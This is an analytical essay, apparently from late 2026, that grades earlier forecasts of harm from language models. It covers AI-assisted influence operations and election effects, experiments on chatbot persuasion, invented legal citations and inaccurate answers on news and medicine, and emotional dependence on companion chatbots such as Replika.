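OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to a natural experiment. An operator in the Rybar network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets with a single prompt, and six accounts on X each posted one. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, was seen over 150,000 times, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, was seen 57 times. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following mattered more than the tweets being machine-written. Six tweets prove little by themselves,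 but the result fits those of the other operations.

The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the Russian group invented a researcher, Mia Clark, to head a think tank on Latin America. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the group spread fake audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In May, during protests in Bolivia, it released another fake recording claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The think tank's staff in Latin America produced most of its research themselves, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

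Johnson calls these the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported, although two operations had already reached the low end of 4 in February. But a planted article on a news site is enough for a 4 even if almost nobody reads it, and an official denial shows that a government noticed a rumour, not that the public believed it. The Iranian articles and comments drew little reaction on social media. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

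All of this comes from OpenAI, which is describing the abuse of its own product and has a commercial interest in seeming both vigilant and harmless. It also cannot see operations that use other models, unless their operators use ChatGPT as well.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

About a year after ChatGPT's launch, Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* judged that AI had changed the information landscape less than people first expected. It still warned of smaller-scale risks, such as a last-minute fake that keeps people from voting or a politician dismissing a real recording as fabricated.

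Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, gathered evidence from the elections that followed. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of the content that fact-checkers examined. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6 per cent of the election misinformation it collected, and the most common trick was still taking a real image or quotation out of context. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms.

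Slovakia's 2023 election looked like the disaster experts had feared. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging it, and his pro-Russian rival won. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the result. Many Slovaks distrusted their institutions and already sympathised with Russia, which would explain both why people shared the clip and why the rival won.

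Most of these counts cover fake pictures, video and audio, or items that fact-checkers noticed. The early warnings were mainly about text, which Goldstein and colleagues chose to study partly because it is so hard to recognise as machine-made. A fact-checker who debunks a false rumour on Facebook usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it. The percentages are therefore much better evidence about deepfakes than about the volume of machine-written posts.

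Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, the effect would have shown up as gaps between polls and results or as odd turnout patterns, even without a good count of fakes. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections but leaves room for subtle ones. That seems right. American intelligence agencies made a similar assessment of foreign operations in September 2024, saying that AI was speeding up parts of the work without transforming it.

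Two years later, AI was widespread in American political advertising. By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026) reported that spending had reached at least $137 million and that the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising, had counted 220 such ads. Deck (2026) puts the final total for the midterms at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90 per cent of the ads.

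If $187 million is 3,000 times the 2024 figure, campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads that year, and growth from so small a base will look large. The $187 million is a little over 1 per cent of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for the whole 2024 cycle. But campaigns spent the money on showing the ads, so this time the ads were widely seen as well as numerous.

Much of that exposure was to video advertisements from domestic political groups, whereas writers between 2019 and 2023 had warned of hidden operators flooding the internet with text. Some campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage, but others fabricated scenes, such as a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. That was dishonest, but spending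 totals and disclosure rates cannot show whether the ads changed any votes.

### Why mass persuasion is hard

Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted in 2023 that cheaper misinformation would change little. In a later review, Simon and Altay explain why. They argue that the fear of a flood of misinformation rests on three assumptions: that AI will produce more misinformation than reliable information, that this misinformation will reach people and hold their attention, and that it will persuade them. They accept the first for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

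Propaganda's reach is limited mainly by people's time and attention. Most people get their news from a few familiar sources, and during an election they are already swamped with messages. Lies were also easy to produce before AI, since anyone could put a false caption on an old photograph. Studies of online behaviour find that exposure to false and inflammatory content is concentrated in a small fringe of people who seek it out and can already find as much as they want online. On this view, producing more of it has no effect unless some people want more than they can already find.

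Persuasion is difficult even when a message gets through. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. Turnout shifted slightly, by much less than commentators tend to assume. Tailoring messages to the reader did little in early tests, though Goldstein and colleagues had expected it to make them more effective. In one study, messages that GPT-4 had written for a particular reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

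Simon and Altay then ask why so many people expected otherwise. They draw on the psychologist Amy Orben's idea of a repeating cycle of "technology panics", in which each new medium sets off the same alarm and people learn little from the last one. They also argue that AI companies gain if the public thinks their products are powerful, that bold claims win attention for academics and journalists, and that politicians would rather be seen to act on a new technology than tackle older threats to democracy.

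This is a plausible explanation of why the alarm was so loud, and it fits OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 quite well. But it cannot show that the alarm was mistaken, because people can exaggerate a danger for selfish reasons and still be right that it exists. Only the evidence on attention and persuasion can show that the alarm was mistaken.

There are reasonable objections to that evidence. An average effect of zero does not rule out small effects, and some elections are decided by a few thousand votes. The experiments mostly took place in American general elections, where voters know the candidates and have firm loyalties. Simon and Altay accept that AI content might matter more where few other messages circulate, and several of the operations in OpenAI's reports targeted smaller media markets in Africa and Latin America.

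Propagandists also have goals other than changing votes. Goldstein and colleagues mention distraction, in which an operator buries an awkward story under other material without persuading anyone. The Chinese activity that OpenAI described in February 2026 was largely intimidation. A user with links to law enforcement described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, whose work included forging documents, posing as American officials and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. Studies of voting would miss that harm, and a study of any one election might miss a campaign like the one in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, whose operators generated comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills.

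### Conversations that change minds

The most serious challenge to the sceptics comes from experiments in which people converse with chatbots. Unlike the messages in advertising research, which people only glance at, a chatbot can ask someone what they think and answer their particular objections.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with a chatbot could change voters' preferences during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly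 four times the effect of video ads that researchers had tested in the two previous elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and were less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

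*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared their views with those of a control group. A conversation with the model GPT-4o changed views about 41 per cent more than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personalising the arguments made much less difference. The most persuasive combination moved people about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale, and about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It also made more false claims,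 and about 30 per cent of its factual statements were inaccurate.

These effects are large and come from randomised experiments with big samples, so they undercut any claim that political views hardly change. But two results count against the early warnings. Tailoring a message to the reader added little, as the sceptics had said. The extra persuasive power came from arguments packed with information in a long conversation, the kind of exposure that is hardest to get.

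The participants were paid to talk, but a campaign would have to find voters willing to do so voluntarily. If 1 per cent of voters talked to a chatbot and each moved by 4 points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.04 points, less than an ordinary advertising campaign might achieve by reaching everyone. Simon and Altay cite research finding that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale up than persuasion by chatbot.

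That obstacle would largely disappear if a company, or a government with power over one, built political persuasion into a chatbot people already use every day. Simon and Altay answer that no AI company has said it will sell politicians such access, that the law would forbid it in many countries, and that users would probably resent it. In a survey they cite, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news. These reasons for reassurance are weaker than the evidence on advertising because they all depend on choices and habits that could change.

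### Four explanations for the missing wave

The warning may have been mistaken, and for the 2024 elections this is the best-supported explanation. The cost argument was correct about text but rested on the assumption that text was the scarce ingredient, when distribution and trust were scarcer. The batch of tweets with 57 and 150,000 views supports this explanation. So does the effort that the Russian operators put into building a fake institution with real staff, because they needed credibility that a text generator could not supply.

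Another possibility is that precautions prevented the harm, but this needs its own evidence. The GPT-2 delay is not evidence for it, because others had published similar models and the people OpenAI could observe had no means of using them. The evidence for later controls is somewhat better, since OpenAI banned accounts and its models refused requests. But the campaigns it shut down in 2024 had failed to find an audience before it intervened. When the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, and later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. Goldstein and colleagues noted in 2023 that slightly weaker models were publicly available without restrictions. If controls on chatbots had been holding back a wave of propaganda, operators should have produced it with those models.

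Machine-written propaganda may also have had effects that nobody has detected. This is quite likely for the volume of text, which researchers cannot reliably count, and for shifts of opinion too small to show in polls. But it is a poor defence of the predictions that AI would upend elections, because nobody could have overlooked that.

The last explanation is that the harm is still to come. The highest rating in OpenAI's reports rose from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, spending on AI ads has jumped, and the persuasion experiments show an ability that no campaign has yet used at scale. But each of these signs has another possible explanation. The more successful operations relied on planted articles and fake audio, and the advertising was open and domestic. The World Economic Forum's two-year window closed in January 2026, so a surge in 2028 would not make that ranking correct. A covert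 campaign that measurably changed opinion through cheaply produced text or one-to-one conversation would vindicate the older, vaguer warnings, but nobody had documented one by December 2026.

### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right | Partly right | None given | None given |
| Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021 | Right | Right | None given | None given |
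| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Right | Partly right | None given | None given |
| Predictions of upheaval in the 2024 elections | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier (sceptics), 2023 | Right | Partly right | Right for 2024; cannot yet tell for 2026 | None given |

The three research warnings get their marks for kind of harm because propagandists did adopt language models. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues also described the working method correctly. Every operation in OpenAI's first report mixed machine-written material with older methods, and people stayed in charge. OpenAI loses half its mark for mechanism because it expected low-skilled abusers to be a more immediate threat than they were, as it admitted within the year.

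Goldstein and colleagues were right about fluent foreign-language text and wider access. A commercial company in Israel ran one of the five campaigns in 2024, and supporters of an alleged cult leader ran another from several countries at once. The kind of chatbot they described, which works on one person at a time, has appeared in fraud before politics. A scam network that OpenAI banned used a flirtatious AI receptionist to draw in Indonesian men before human operators took over, and probably cheated hundreds of people a month. Tailored political persuasion, the most alarming item on their list, has not yet appeared at scale.

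None of these three predicted how large the effect would be or when it would come. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo took a greater risk of being wrong by putting years on his propaganda forecasts. The predictions of upheaval in 2024 also had a date, but the upheaval did not happen. They were partly right about the kind of harm, because AI fakes did circulate in many of that year's elections.

The sceptics identified the right bottleneck and were right about 2024. They were only partly right about the mechanism, because people proved easier to persuade in conversation than the sceptics' account would suggest. They can't be judged on 2026 until studies show whether the new advertising, or the more successful covert operations, changed any minds.

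## Did chatbots mislead people by getting facts wrong?

The difficulty of finding an audience held back machine-written propaganda, but it doesn't protect people from a chatbot's factual errors, because they asked the question and are reading the answer. They have to protect themselves by checking, and the critics of 2021 doubted that fluent prose would prompt them to do so.

### Why a language model makes things up

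American lawyers identify a court decision by a short code that gives a volume number, an abbreviated series title and a page, such as 995 F.2d 348. A model that has read many thousands of these codes reproduces the pattern easily. For a famous case, the training text repeats the same digits so often that the right ones are by far the most likely. An obscure case may appear only once or twice, which leaves many sets of digits about equally probable. The model produces one of them, whether or not any such case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which 995 F.2d 348, the code for Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., is attached to a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas.

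*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender and her co-authors, argued that language models string words together without reference to meaning, but readers habitually imagine a person behind the text and guess at what that person knows and intends. No one is accountable if the text is wrong. As an example of the harm an error can cause, the paper described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and her co-authors feared that such errors would be harder to notice in longer fluent passages, which would have fewer clumsy phrases to make a reader suspicious.

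Weidinger and colleagues expected false answers to do harm, especially in medicine and law. They also warned that users could end up less well informed and that trust in shared information could decline. They attributed the risk "in part" to statistical methods that are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect information.

Neither group estimated how often a model would be wrong or which users its errors would harm. The harms that Bender and colleagues listed in their conclusion mostly involved prejudice and extremism, and their closest example of harm from a plain factual error was the wrongful arrest.

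### Invented precedents in court

The first famous case came in June 2023, when a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 for relying on decisions that did not exist. The judge attached one of the fakes, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first imported the fake case as ordinary text, with links to other fake cases, but removed it within a few days.

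Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

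Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the American entries by year. National Magazine (2026) gives a separate count of Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases. Courts blamed AI for about three-quarters of them.

| Year | American decisions involving a lawyer | Canadian decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | Not counted |
| 2024 | 14 | 7 |
| 2025 | 207 | 80 |
| 2026 | 361 (to 10 October) | 51 (to 13 April) |

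The rise may now have ended. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth, and that he mostly attributes the fall to better models and tools. Some of the fall probably reflects delays in recording cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its cases date from before 2026, yet it held only 690 in mid-December 2025. The last two weeks of December can hardly account for the other roughly 250 cases, so Charlotin must have found many of them later. The counts for the second half of 2026 will probably rise in the same way.

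None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI, and the database misses every fake that no judge noticed or wrote about. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That is reasonable for 2,334 decisions spread over dozens of countries, though the cases that went unnoticed are the ones most likely to have affected a judgment.

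There is better evidence about who makes these mistakes. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill examined, and lawyers for 587. Liu and colleagues note that people representing themselves usually cannot afford a commercial legal database and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They also stand to gain the most from free legal help. Lawyers who failed to check the chatbot's output have tended to say they lacked time.

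Most of the recorded harm is wasted money and effort. In cases involving lawyers, the median amount American courts ordered was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges also have to search for decisions that don't exist. The stakes can be higher, as in a murder appeal described in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, where ChatGPT had invented police testimony. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

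### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of chatbots on current affairs. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 30 questions drawn from ones audiences had asked. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added a slant of their own.

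EBU (2025) announced that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, but the share with significant inaccuracies was 20 per cent. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers and included giving no source or citing one that didn't support the claim. The full report, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), shows that Gemini raised the average, with a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants.

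Errors were more common when the facts were still changing, as the mechanism would suggest. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The death toll kept changing as rescuers found more bodies, while the number of host countries had been settled for years.

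The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they compete with chatbots for readers and used the report to call for regulation. Their journalists judged how well the chatbots had handled the journalists' own work. Nobody judged human-written summaries by the same standard, so the test cannot show whether a chatbot does worse than a news editor working quickly. However, the test's questions and criteria are public, and the journalists reported an improvement that did not help the broadcasters' case. On a like-for-like comparison, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC test to 37 per cent. Over the same period, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

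The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The only later data come from a different test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Elite Content Marketer, a marketing website, reports that NewsGuard found false claims in 18 per cent of answers in 2024, 35 per cent in August 2025 and about 29 per cent in January 2026. Those figures are second-hand, but they suggest that progress on news has been uneven.

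The share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom asks a broader question and puts the figure at one in five (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). If use grew from 7 to 10 per cent while the rate of bad answers fell by as much as it did between the two BBC tests, the total number of bad answers would stay roughly the same.

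The number of people misled is unknown, because the journalists graded the chatbots' answers but did not question readers. A BBC survey found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Many errors therefore probably went unchallenged.

### Medical advice

The recorded harm from chatbots' bad medical advice consists mainly of individual cases, although such advice sounds like the most dangerous item on Weidinger and colleagues' list. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not confirm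 what advice he had received. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide as a substitute.

AI systems have also done well in some medical tests. In a Microsoft study published in Science and described in the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent, even though the physicians could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. A critic in 2021 who imagined a machine with no grasp of medicine would not have expected these results.

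In the study, the AI played the doctor, and a simulated case supplied whatever information it asked for. A person at home, by contrast, has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. When the models were given written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models to work through the same scenarios did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than a control group that used other methods. Participants left out important details and sometimes did not use the right answer when the model gave it.

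The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgot to say. But it found a weakness that neither of the 2021 papers had emphasized. The early critics worried about users trusting wrong answers, whereas many participants in the trial had a good source of advice and could not benefit from it. Nobody has yet counted how many people in a whole population have been harmed by false medical advice from chatbots, or how many chatbots have sent to a doctor in time.

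### Could the fault be reduced?

Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. The earliest models, versions of GPT-3.5, invented about 25 per cent of their citations, while a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 invented 1.23 per cent. This drop contradicts a strict reading of the idea that a model only stitches together word patterns, by which a bigger or better model should go on inventing things at much the same rate.

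The rate of invented cases then rose again, reaching 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Statistical testing showed that the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited had typically been cited by other documents more than 500 times, compared with a low of 105 for GPT-4o. Lesser-known cases may improve a legal argument, but they also make each citation harder to check.

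Error rates vary considerably by model and subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models invented between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of the academic references they supplied. The models with the lowest and highest rates were both small and cheap.

A model with a search tool can fetch documents and continue the text from them, so it no longer has to rely on its memory of the training data. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that when models had a search tool, whether they used it determined how often they invented statutes. Working from memory, the same models had cited 16,209 laws that were not in the statute book and 3,606 non-existent sections of real laws.

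Search reduces chatbots' errors but does not eliminate them. Legal research products that retrieve real documents still produced errors 17 to 33 per cent of the time in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also describes retrieval as a partial improvement, and reports that a reporter covering AI lost his job for publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent.

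The number of errors that reach a court or a journal depends on more than the error rate. For citations it is roughly

E = N × k × r × (1 − c)

where N is the number of documents people write with a chatbot, k is the number of citations in each, r is the share that the model invents and c is the share of inventions that somebody catches before publication. The fall from 25 to 6.57 per cent cuts r by a factor of 3.8. If N × k grows more than that and people check no better than before, the total rises. This is probably what happened in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. They were most common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career researchers.

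Weidinger and colleagues argued that a more accurate model could be more dangerous. Their argument depends on users catching a smaller share of errors as models make fewer. Suppose, for example, that a model makes up 25 of every 100 citations and users catch 90 per cent of the fakes, so 2.5 go unnoticed. If a better model makes up only 5 but its users grow careless and catch 40 per cent, 3 go unnoticed. The legal counts up to early 2026 are consistent with this, but growth in use would explain them equally well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how often people check chatbots' answers year after year, which the surveys of trust don't do.

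Despite the falling rates, critics make a good point that a model with search still has no independent test of truth and can treat a bad source as a good one. In the broadcasters' test, Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented material from a satirical radio sketch as news, altered a quotation, and linked to a video from a different organisation. The programme it named was real, so a reader who checked only that the programme existed would not have caught these errors.

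Automated checking has similar limits. Liu and colleagues built a tool that used GPT-5 to look up citations in legal briefs. It caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only about four in ten of the problems it flagged were real, based on its combined score of 55 per cent for catching errors and avoiding false alarms. It caught barely half of the wrong page references.

Those who think the warnings were overdone can reply that chatbots should be compared with whatever people would have used otherwise. Physicians missed most of the hardest diagnoses in Microsoft's study. A person who cannot afford a lawyer might have filed a worse document without a chatbot, or none. This argument is strong where a controlled comparison exists, such as for diagnosis in simulated cases. It is weaker in law, because a fabricated precedent wastes other people's time and nobody has compared the filings of self-represented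 people with and without AI.

The strict reading of the theory is wrong on the narrow question, because developers greatly reduced factual errors by improving the models and connecting them to search. But the problem persisted, and a model from late 2025 could still be five times as bad on one measure as a model from the year before.

### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
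| Bender and colleagues, 2021: readers will take fluent machine text for the word of someone accountable | Partly right | Partly right | None given | None given |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021: false legal and medical advice will cause harm | Right | Right | None given | None given |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021: a more accurate model may do more harm | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | None given | None given |
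| The optimists: invented citations will fade as models improve and courts punish offenders | Partly right | Partly right | None given | None given |

Bender and colleagues correctly anticipated how readers would treat machine-written text. Lawyers, reporters and scientists all passed on falsehoods from it that they could have checked. The warning earns half marks for the kind of harm because the harms it expected to follow were mostly prejudice and extremism. It also earns half marks for the mechanism because a model with access only to word patterns should not have improved as much as these did, or outscored physicians.

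Weidinger and colleagues get full marks for their main claim largely because of the legal record, since the medical evidence alone would not be enough. Their cautious "in part" also helped, because it allowed for the possibility that search and better training would make a difference.

Liu and colleagues describe the optimists' case as a prevailing argument, then dispute it. Error rates did fall, and the number of court cases may have started to fall in 2026, later than a reader of the 2023 headlines might have hoped. The fines did less than the optimists expected. American judges have raised them repeatedly, explaining that smaller fines did not deter people.

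## Did people become dependent on chatbots?

Lawyers submitted invented precedents to courts because they trusted a program's answers without checking them. People had also trusted programs with their feelings decades before language models existed, so the writers who warned about dependence had more history to draw on than those who warned about machine-written propaganda.

### ELIZA and Replika

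In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. The program looked for keywords in each typed sentence and used fixed rules to rearrange the words around them, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the person had been unhappy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months but, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room. When he suggested examining people's sessions, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

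These stories show that people will confide in something they know is a machine. They come from one laboratory and don't show that anyone came to need the program.

Better evidence came from studies of Replika, a companion chatbot that the American company Luka released in 2017 and that later ran partly on language models. Paying users can choose whether it acts as a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Ta and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, read users' reviews and asked other users open-ended questions. Both groups described companionship and emotional support. Two years later, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Laestadius and colleagues found signs of emotional dependence in some users' forum posts. One likely reason was that Replika's messages expressed intense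 needs and demands, which made people feel they had to look after it.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Some users were so attached to their chatbots that they wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version of their companion.

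*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The shift towards negative posts did not appear in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a five-fold increase in the share of posts about mental health, from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. If those percentages apply to all the posts, the number rose from about 4 to about 63. This is a real change, but the evidence for it is a few dozen posts by enthusiasts.

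De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend but less close than to a close family member. A second group of 120 users expected to mourn losing Replika more than losing a favourite brand but less than losing a pet. Both groups came from online communities for Replika fans, and the researchers don't claim that either group represents anyone else. People can also mourn a chatbot that never displaced their friends or obligations, so grief is not the same as emotional reliance.

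### What the warnings predicted

Weidinger and colleagues treated dependence as one of the harms of human-like conversation. They thought users would attribute empathy and a stable identity to a fluent chatbot and then trust it too much. They cited an experiment in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. They thought people might also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so they could talk without fear of being judged. A company that collected these disclosures could use them for surveillance or to build "addictive applications". They labelled all of these risks "anticipated" and called for further analysis. They also listed companionship agents among the products that language models might make possible, although Replika already had users.

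In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI warned about a different kind of dependence, in which people trust a model too much and miss its mistakes. It said that dependency "may hinder the development of new skills", or even cause people to lose important ones, and that the problem would probably grow as models became more capable and more widely used. It also said cautious wording might not help, because users could come to trust a model that sounds modest. The section on overreliance doesn't mention loneliness or attachment. But in that section, published a month after the Replika episode, OpenAI did ask developers to consider how changes to a model's tone or perceived personality would affect users.

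On 1 May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, published *The Luring Test*, a post by Atleson, one of its lawyers, as Computer Weekly reported at the time. He argued that companies could tap into "unearned human trust", because people tend to think machines are impartial and because personal pronouns and emojis make a chatbot seem to be on the user's side. He feared that companies would use this trust to steer people into harmful decisions about money, health, housing or work, or would slip advertisements into a chatbot's answers. He also listed companionship among the rapidly expanding uses of chatbots.

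None of the three documents sets out the whole process, but together they imply one:

1. A program talks like a person, so users treat it as one.
2. Users tell it things they would tell few people.
3. They come to trust it.
4. They rely on it, for comfort or for thinking, and turn less to other people or to their own judgement.

People can come to rely on chatbots emotionally or for intellectual work. These two kinds of reliance need separate scores, because someone can use a chatbot for every essay without feeling anything for it.

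### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. That autumn, its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab to survey more than 4,000 users and run a randomised trial.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text, a neutral professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: talking about anything, answering a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or discussing a daily impersonal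 topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the month. Neither result means much, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot and the season may have been responsible. The clearer finding was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and more prone to compulsive use, and socialised less.

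The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, however, so the trial's best-known result is a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely each person had been at the start, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for the same reason. Most participants showed little dependence. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average person used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day, close to the minimum. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

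### Does the predicted process hold?

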